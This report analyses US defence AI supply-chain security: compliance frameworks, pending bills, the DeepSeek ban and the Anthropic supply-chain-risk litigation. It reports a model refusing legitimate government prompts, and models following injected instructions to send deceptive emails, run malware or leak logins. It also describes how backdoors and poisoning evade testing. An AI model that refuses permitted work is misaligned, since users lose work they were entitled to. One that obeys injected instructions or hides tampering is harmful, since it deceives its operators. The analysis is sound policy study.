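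The definition of a supplier includes only organisations that have an agreement with the Pentagon itself, which leaves out a firm that labels images for a developer, or a foreign company whose open-weight model an integrator has downloaded. Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC*, a guide from a compliance consultancy, assumes that the duties extend to subcontractors. The Pentagon could extend them that far by requiring suppliers to pass the terms on, but the section contains no such requirement.

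A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires the Pentagon itself to adopt a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, covering model tampering, prompt injection, supply-chain attacks and malicious code in model files. It also calls for testing and auditing standards to protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". A review of the department's existing practices, including its use of unauthorised AI software, was due in Congress by 31 August 2026.

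### How far implementation has got

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. According to the lawyer Matthew Ferraro's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), it requires only an implementation plan with a timetable, and a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion article published in July, noted that this date had passed and asked what the framework would do. Elevate's guide, also written after the June date, still describes the framework as unfinished.

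The Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework or a matching change to DFARS by December 2026. There is also no public confirmation that it delivered the two reports. It may have sent them to the committees privately, which would be normal for documents that describe weaknesses in military systems.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) suggests that the AI framework could be slow to take effect. Ferraro traces CMMC to a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019. Contractors first had to comply in November 2025, almost six years later. At the same pace, the AI framework would take effect in late 2031.

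### CMMC without outside auditors

The Pentagon established CMMC in 2020 to make sure contractors follow its cybersecurity rules, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The programme now has three levels. Level 2 has 110 requirements for protecting information that is sensitive but not secret, such as engineering drawings.

Since November 2025, contractors have had to assess themselves against the first two levels. Outside auditors were to start certifying many of them on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended this second phase on 13 July. It argued that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). A memo of 3 September ordered contracting officers to remove the outside audit requirement from contracts, but contractors must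 still assess themselves.

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build its AI framework on a programme that has lost most of its independent checks. If the framework took effect in this form, suppliers would largely assess their own security. Even full certification would leave gaps, because the 110 requirements mainly protect the confidentiality of documents. A contractor could meet all of them and still train a recognition model on images that a bribed employee had mislabelled.

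The cost of compliance is a serious objection. Small suppliers told Reuters they faced bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for auditors, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports the estimates the Pentagon relied on, which put the cost of certification for a small business at $593,800 if it needs an outside audit and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. The Pentagon gave up the independent check when it suspended the audits. Assuming the two groups of businesses are similar, this removed only about a third of the cost (1 − 388,600 ÷ 593,800 ≈ 35%).

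These sums matter far more to a small supplier than to a frontier developer. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, Lyndon Lattie of SmartCert said his five-person company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an audit, pay the auditor and fix any problems. That is almost $40,000 per employee. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research, even $593,800 is only about 0.06% of that budget. Protection against a foreign intelligence service would cost much more than CMMC compliance, but the companies that most need it are also best able to pay for it.

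Lattie told the hearing that "the answer is not to lower the bar; the threat is real," according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. He wants the government to mark clearly which information needs protection, so that fewer companies have to pay to protect it. The Pentagon's task force on reforming CMMC agreed that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of affected companies. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, but the outside audits were still on hold at the time of the hearing. The same approach would suit AI. A supplier of a small recognition model could put most of its security effort into the training images, the weights and the list of people who can change them.

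### Paper compliance and the price of integrity

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, criticized CMMC on different grounds in September, saying that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment records a contractor's condition at a single moment. The problem is worse for AI, because one update can make an assessment obsolete. This is a reason to check more often, and it applies to self-assessments as much as to audits.

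Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a November 2026 settlement of claims that two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, billed the government while knowing that they had not met its cybersecurity requirements. The alleged failures lasted from January 2018 to October 2024 and included missing security plans and inaccurate assessments, though the government did not identify a breach. The $13 million settlement gives other contractors a reason to assess themselves honestly, but it also suggests that a false assessment can stand for nearly seven years when nobody checks it.

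Many contractors seem to want outside certification anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 78.2% of respondents to a Redspin survey were continuing towards certification or already had it. Redspin is paid to assess contractors, so it benefits from this finding, and its respondents may be more committed to certification than most contractors. Some of the pressure comes from larger contractors, since only 23.3% of those surveyed were relaxing the requirement for their own subcontractors.

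The main argument for making such checks compulsory is that the market rewards developers for availability but gives them too little incentive to ensure integrity. A buyer can't see whether a model contains a backdoor, so a careful developer can't easily charge more than a careless one. Much of the damage from a compromise would also fall on people other than the developer.

Suppose better controls cost a developer $50 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a serious compromise from 2% to 1%. If a compromise would cost the company $1 billion, the controls save it an average of $10 million a year (1% of $1 billion), so it has no financial reason to buy them. If the compromise would also do $20 billion of damage to the armed forces and other users, the controls are worth $210 million a year to the country as a whole, about four times their cost.

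These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much a given control lowers the risk, so the argument supports having some requirements but cannot establish how strict they should be. Section 1513 leaves that judgement to the Pentagon, which must weigh the national security benefits against the downsides of slowing AI development, and tailor its rules narrowly to what each supplier does. Ferraro expects the rules to influence security well beyond defence because the Pentagon buys so much. That would help with the market's failure to reward integrity, but a developer with large commercial sales could give up military contracts if the rules were too expensive to follow.

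### Voluntary: government testing before release

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* identifies it as Executive Order 14409. The order directs agencies to develop a framework through which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models. According to MeriTalk, this access can last up to 30 days and comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences, permits or approval for new models.

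The order also set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Through it, companies can volunteer to have the Pentagon scan their systems for software vulnerabilities before release, according to Military Times. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the 30 days as a chance to find weaknesses in places such as electricity grids and public hospitals before a model with hacking skills becomes available. He said the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all seemed to have agreed that this was a good idea. A company that agrees in principle can still decline when it is in a hurry to release a model.

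Early access works well for testing what a model can do, since examiners can give it hacking tasks and count how many it solves. It is much less useful for finding a backdoor. Examiners who see only the model face the same difficulty as the TrojAI teams, but they must examine much larger systems and finish within a month. They would learn more about tampering from the training data and the developer's records of who changed what.

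Government access can also create risks. RAND's list of attack routes includes extra copies of sensitive data in less secure places. A copy of the weights on a government network would give thieves a second target. An agency could avoid this by examining the model on the developer's computers.

Secrecy makes these arrangements hard to judge from outside. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that members of Congress criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Officials should not publish the details of a test, because an attacker could use them to design a backdoor that passes. But they could reveal which models they had examined, for how long and with what kind of access, without helping an attacker much. A foreign buyer of one of these models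 would then know whether anyone had checked it for tampering.

### Proposed: reviews, reports and standards

None of the following bills had become law by 1 December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

| Bill | Main proposal | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5601 | Security reports from the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers | In a Senate committee since 29 September |
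| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards for protecting models and using AI in cyber defence | In a House committee since 22 October |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory review by the National Security Agency (NSA) before release | In two House committees since 10 November |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Incident reporting and audits for frontier developers | Its Democratic co-author is rewriting it |

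The American AI Security Act would replace the voluntary 30-day period with a requirement that developers give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend this by another 30. It would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, a developer could release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's two sponsors, argues that private testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

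This review would be more useful against tampering than examining the model alone, because reviewers would have access to training information, although the bill directs them to look for dangerous abilities. If the government misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so an agency without enough skilled staff would delay every release by up to two months while stopping few dangerous ones. Modified models need a new review only if the change is substantial, and a developer may not consider an ordinary update substantial even if an attacker has put a backdoor in it.

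S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, comes closer to addressing the problem of integrity. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would cover companies that have, or are seeking, AI contracts with the Pentagon worth at least $100 million in total. A company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did. An integrator with a $150 million contract would be covered if it built its product on a frontier developer's model.

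These companies would have to report how they vet staff, control access, secure their supply chains, and protect their models from theft and tampering. They would submit the information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would also report known or suspected incidents such as espionage, sabotage or manipulation of a model. If something posed an acute risk to national security, they would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon, which would then have seven days to inform the Armed Services committees.

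The thresholds exempt small firms from the requirements, which answers the objection that security rules shut them out of defence work. But they also exempt a small integrator with a $5 million contract to supply a recognition model, even though its system could be just as dangerous if someone tampered with it. A Pentagon official could still use the contract to ask such a firm for the same information.

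Recertifying every 90 days suits a product that changes constantly, but the reports describe policies and measures and include no test of whether they work. The 72-hour rule depends on the company recognising what has happened. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. If the 72 hours had started only then, it could have notified the Pentagon as late as 12 days after the attack began. A patient spy who altered training data might go unnoticed for much longer, and the 72 hours would not start until someone suspected the tampering.

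The AI Cyber Defense Act is much milder. It would have NIST work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary ways to detect and prevent them. NIST would have to start this work within 180 days and publish the results within a year of finishing, but MeriTalk points out that the bill sets no deadline for finishing. The bill's provisions on protecting models focus on copying and do little about tampering.

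The FRONTIER Act is harder to assess because its contents are changing. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee session in September and for new language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it in November. Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If such a system had a hidden loyalty and passed it on to the models it helped build, those audits might be one of the few chances for outsiders to notice it. The Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

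### The unfinished defence act for 2027

Some of these ideas could become law sooner through the next defence act, which Congress regards as must-pass legislation. The House approved its version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 1 December the act still had no final text, and members of both parties were trying to add export controls on AI chips.

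The House version would set up a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, from development and testing to purchase and operation. A single unit that found a strange mistranslation, for example, would probably dismiss it as an ordinary error. Under the programme, an analyst could report it centrally, and staff might then discover that other units had seen the same fault.

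The House Armed Services Committee's bill placed that programme alongside a framework for deploying new AI models. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes the framework's purpose as speeding up the onboarding, security authorisation and deployment of models on the Pentagon's platforms. The two aims can be compatible if officials speed up approval by reusing good test results, but they conflict if officials do it by accepting the supplier's word. The framework is Section 1512 of the committee's bill, but the Section 1512 that Congress passed for 2026 covers something quite different.

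The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the FY 2027 NDAA would create a department-wide system for deploying AI agents and require the military services to follow the same process for authorising software, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Suppliers would not have to prove the same thing to each service, but a compromised agent that passed once could be approved in all of them.

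### Rules outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. But many armed forces use general commercial models, which the Act covers when their developers offer them on the European market. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect both the model and the computers that hold it.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet this duty. Signatories state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. This resembles RAND's approach, except that each developer sets its own target. Besides protecting against theft, the code's measures include checking training data for signs of tampering. Signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights,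 within five days, compared with three days for an acute risk under S. 5601.

Britain published a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. It covers data poisoning, and developers who follow it document where their data came from. The Ministry of Defence has a separate directive on dependable AI that binds its own programmes and applies to suppliers mainly through their contracts. NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of military AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability. These guide its members but give NATO no power to inspect or certify a developer.

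China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public and exclude systems that organisations use only internally, and the Chinese military publishes little about what it requires of its AI suppliers. For public services, an official standard requires developers to sample their training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Few other official documents specify such a concrete check on training data, but this one is designed to find forbidden content. A few hundred poisoned documents could pass it because they would make up far less than 5% of a large source and need not contain anything a censor would object to.

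## Excluding suppliers: Chinese models and the Anthropic case

Security rules help a buyer only if the developer follows them and reports honestly. A buyer that doubts this and can't verify the model can exclude the supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Exclusion doesn't require anyone to find a trigger, and it can also cover future versions.

Testing may not make models from a distrusted source safe enough to use. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models from such a source are compromised, and that a ministry screens them with the detector from the earlier procurement example (90% detection rate, 5% false-alarm rate). Ten compromised models and 855 clean ones pass, so about one in 87 of the approved models is compromised. If one in 1,000 models from a trusted source is compromised, an untested model from that source is less than a tenth as likely to be compromised as an approved model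 from the distrusted source.

Nobody knows these rates, so exclusion depends on a judgement about the maker. The United States has excluded DeepSeek because officials fear the influence of a foreign government. It has also excluded Anthropic, an American company, over limits the company declared openly.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

The defence act for 2026, which also contains Section 1513, bars DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems. The ban also covers models from High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, and contractors' use of these models in Pentagon work. It applies whether or not anyone has found a fault in a particular model.

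The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models, published an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI ran the downloadable weights on its own servers, so its results apply to the models, not to DeepSeek's app. In one test, evaluators gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and placed malicious instructions in material the agents had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the evaluation, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. Some sent deceptive emails, ran malware or gave away login details.

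In another test, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Both results are good reasons to keep the model away from sensitive documents and passwords, but neither shows that anyone planted the weakness. An agent that follows instructions hidden in an email will do so whether a Chinese spy, a criminal or an American wrote them. CAISI reported no deliberate backdoor, but its tests were not designed to find one, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

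The distinction affects the remedy. A developer can train a model to resist injected instructions better, and the operator can limit the agent's permissions in the meantime. If the developer planted a backdoor, asking it for a better version would be pointless. CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote worse code after politically sensitive words. This case falls between the two, because DeepSeek's own training probably caused the effect, but probably unintentionally.

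CAISI has also evaluated later Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it found to be much more heavily censored in Chinese than in English. Censorship is a deliberate limit, but Chinese rules openly require it. A censored summary of Chinese politics could mislead an intelligence analyst, but a tester can detect the censorship by asking about forbidden subjects.

American lawmakers have urged a wider ban on Chinese models in US systems, and one bill on the subject, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, remains a proposal. A wider ban is hard to define because companies build on one another's models. If it covered only products sold by Chinese companies, it would miss Cursor's Moonshot-based coding model and any backdoor that model had inherited. It could be extended to every derived model, but it would then depend on suppliers knowing and disclosing what they had built on.

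### From a government policy to "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a group of models that Anthropic supplies to national security users through partner companies. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

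Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. These limits were contract terms, and according to Anthropic's evidence, the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the models.

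In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a similar clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

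Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic said that giving up these limits would contradict its founding purpose. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

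The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what it may do and that suppliers should not add their own limits. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Michael later said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing an incoming missile would have no time for such a call. Joel Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the later appeal, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor of critical AI that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will be available when needed.

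Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly addressing different questions. The Pentagon could have accepted Anthropic's warning about what the model can do reliably and still insisted that officers should decide when to take the risk. The surveillance dispute was harder to settle this way, because Anthropic objected to some uses even if they were lawful and the model performed them well.

At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade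 military contractors from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws that define the term differently. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after concerns in 2010 that global production of information technology had left the Pentagon open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

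| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Possible result | Surveillance, denial, disruption or degradation of a system | Surveillance, denial, disruption or other manipulation of a product or its information |
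| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information-technology products |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require officials to determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither authorizes a ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for that part of his announcement.

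Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation, that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In his account, the risk grew because Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those set by law, sought a role in approving operations and became hostile in the press. He added that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations that the existing contract clearly allowed.

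The Pentagon's behaviour did not quite match the memo. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". This suggests that he would still accept Anthropic as a supplier on the right terms, which fits the Pentagon's complaint about the terms better than its warning that Anthropic might tamper with its models.

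According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred other contractors from subcontracting work to the company. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may review exclusions under § 4713.

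### Whether Anthropic could change a delivered model

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told Judge Lin's court that once Anthropic hands Claude to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. If it could switch off Claude in a classified system, the Pentagon's fear would be easy to understand, whatever the company's intentions. The weights also don't change by themselves, so a deployed model can't drift in the way Michael described. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model and the Pentagon has to install it.

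MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports that Anthropic made the same argument to the appeals court. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence and no longer relied on the claim that the company could manipulate a deployed model. MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says* reports the company's view that the Pentagon had "abandoned" part of its case and so undermined the whole designation.

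Because Anthropic trains the model, it could in principle build in a limit or a backdoor before delivery. The company replied that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it, by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with known baselines. Judge Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate.

That helped Anthropic in court, although such tests are much better at revealing a general refusal to help with targeting than at finding a backdoor. The tests have this limitation with every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The difficulty of verification is therefore a reason to be cautious with all AI suppliers, and doesn't by itself explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

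Keeping one tested version of a model would protect the Pentagon from unwanted updates, but the department would gradually fall behind opponents with newer models. A supplier can therefore have some power over a military customer even without access to its computers.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She concluded that Congress had written § 3252 to deal with covert acts and hacks. Openly refusing a contract term is quite different from inserting malicious code.

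The government argued that Anthropic's hostility made it less trustworthy and that it might resort to sabotage if it didn't get its way in negotiations. Judge Lin found nothing in the record connecting that hostility to a risk of sabotage. The dispute over a military operation came from an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor. Nobody claimed that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to it. Lin wrote that an IT vendor doesn't become a potential adversary because it asks probing questions or "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

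Judge Lin also found that Hegseth had merely asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable. Neither Michael's memo nor the notices to Congress discussed any, though the law requires the notices to do so. One obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude, and she accepted that the Pentagon was free to do this. The government replied that this would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. That is a real gap if a contractor builds Claude into a weapon's software. But Michael's memo had not given that reason, and Judge Lin noted that ordinary rules offer ways to handle risky subcontractors.

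On the constitutional claims, she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She reasoned in part that officials had not acted as if they really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and agencies later worked with the company on its Mythos model.

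This argument is persuasive against the claim that Anthropic might poison its models, since few officials would invite a suspected saboteur to help secure critical software. It is weaker against the complaint about limits, because the government could reasonably want Claude's abilities and still refuse to depend on a supplier that restricts them. It could also use Mythos to find software flaws while keeping Claude out of weapons, where a refusal could lead to deaths.

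### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military procurement during a war. Two of the three judges pressed Anthropic's lawyer at the May hearing, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026). On 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation, and Anthropic filed a second petition challenging that decision, as Foretek (2026) reports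 in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Katsas began with Anthropic's account of how it trains Claude. The company disables certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains the model on a "constitution", a set of general principles on matters such as harm, privacy and political freedom. Restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

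Katsas concluded from this that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk to national security. The central step in his reasoning, quoted by MeriTalk, was that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Such a failure wouldn't require any access after delivery, because the restriction would already be in the weights when the system entered service.

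The majority then had to decide whether an openly declared restriction counts as a supply-chain risk. It read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. In its view, neither word requires secrecy or a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the majority as saying the law depends on what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it".

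The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. It accepted that the need was urgent enough for the Pentagon to act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the majority pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

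The evidence that Claude had failed government users was fairly thin. Judge Lin's order describes one such case, from 2025, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it and outside partners to fix the problem. Fixing refusals after they occur works well for office use, but not for a missile crew, which can't wait for a fix.

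The majority's prediction is most convincing if the worry is an unforeseen refusal. The Pentagon can test for a specific ban, but it would have much more difficulty predicting how a model trained on broad principles will apply them in a battle that no tester imagined. Even Anthropic cannot list every case in which Claude will refuse. However, other commercial developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the problem would remain if the Pentagon replaced Claude with a rival, though perhaps to a lesser degree.

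### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson accepted that Congress wanted to protect government systems. But according to CCIA, she concluded from the law's wording and history that it concerns "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". An American company that openly builds safety limits into its product doesn't fit that description.

She also worried about how broadly the majority's reading would apply. If refusing to allow a use counts as manipulation, a contractor who can enforce a restriction poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation whenever the Pentagon considers the restriction unreasonable. Every such contractor would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat, as MeriTalk reports.

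Her reading would only stop the Pentagon from using this law, with its reduced procedural protections, to exclude Anthropic. It would not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The Pentagon would still have to address the majority's practical concern, but through contracts and ordinary procurement rules.

### Hidden tampering or openly declared limits

Both opinions depend on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate" in § 4713. Lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. The first two items are sabotage and malicious introduction of an unwanted function, which suggests that the manipulation must be hostile too. The third item, extracting data, weakens that inference because a supplier can extract data without malice. The inference is also weaker because Congress attached "maliciously" only to the second item and wrote "any person" in § 4713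 where § 3252 has "an adversary".

Because of these differences, the two rulings don't strictly contradict each other on what the statutes mean. A court could hold that an open refusal is not subversion by an adversary under § 3252 but is manipulation by a person under § 4713. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the appeals court distinguished Judge Lin's ruling in this way. The rulings are harder to reconcile on retaliation, since Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and the appeals court found no causal link between the speech and the government's actions.

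Hidden tampering and declared limits are very different security problems. A buyer who knows about a limit can test it, negotiate over it or choose another product before lives depend on the system, none of which is possible with an unknown backdoor. But the developer's honesty during contract talks makes no difference to a soldier whose defence system won't fire. The majority's reading is therefore a sensible account of operational risk, while Henderson's better explains why a law about sabotage lets the government act with so little warning.

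If the law covers only hidden tampering, developers need to disclose what they train their models to refuse, because an undisclosed limit could look like subversion. They also need to keep training records that an investigator could check, and to show that they have no secret access to deployed systems. The Pentagon needs to test for refusals in the situations it cares about, and can buy a different system if it dislikes a declared limit.

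If declared limits also count, being open about them is not enough to avoid exclusion. Any developer can build restrictions into a model it trains, so exclusion would depend on whether the developer is willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon rejects. A company could avoid exclusion by accepting all lawful uses. It might also supply a military version without the disputed limits and let the Pentagon check how it was trained. Handing over the weights so that the Pentagon could retrain the model would give the department still more control, but would also create another copy to protect.

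The broader reading could also discourage disclosure. A company that publishes its limits gives officials a reason to exclude it, while a rival with similar but unpublished limits may go unnoticed until its model refuses an order. Companies still have some reason to disclose, because they risk losing contracts if unpublished limits are discovered later. But a buyer worried about hidden behaviour should be wary of rules that make honest suppliers worse off.

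Critics of the ruling sometimes overstate its reach. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff to a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk, which seems unlikely because § 4713 concerns information technology. The firm's other example, a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service if the government doesn't pay, is much closer to what the law covers. Officials must still determine that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures wouldn't be enough, though the Anthropic ruling suggests that judges will rarely question those findings in wartime.

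### The rehearing request and the effect on contractors

The exclusion under § 4713 remains in force even though Anthropic won a permanent injunction from Judge Lin in California. The National Law Review advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement. Depending on their contracts, they may have to find and report any use of Claude in government work, whether directly or through another product, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. A contractor may not know which model a supplier's software uses, so compliance requires the kind of supply-chain records that would also help investigators trace a compromised model. Whether the duty extends to a contractor's general office work will depend on the case.

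On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA, the petition argued that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover nearly every government contractor, that Hegseth had bypassed the law's requirements for notice and response, that the ruling conflicted with earlier decisions on due process, and that it ignored evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with a ruling that defines, for the whole federal government, when a supplier's own restrictions make it a security risk.

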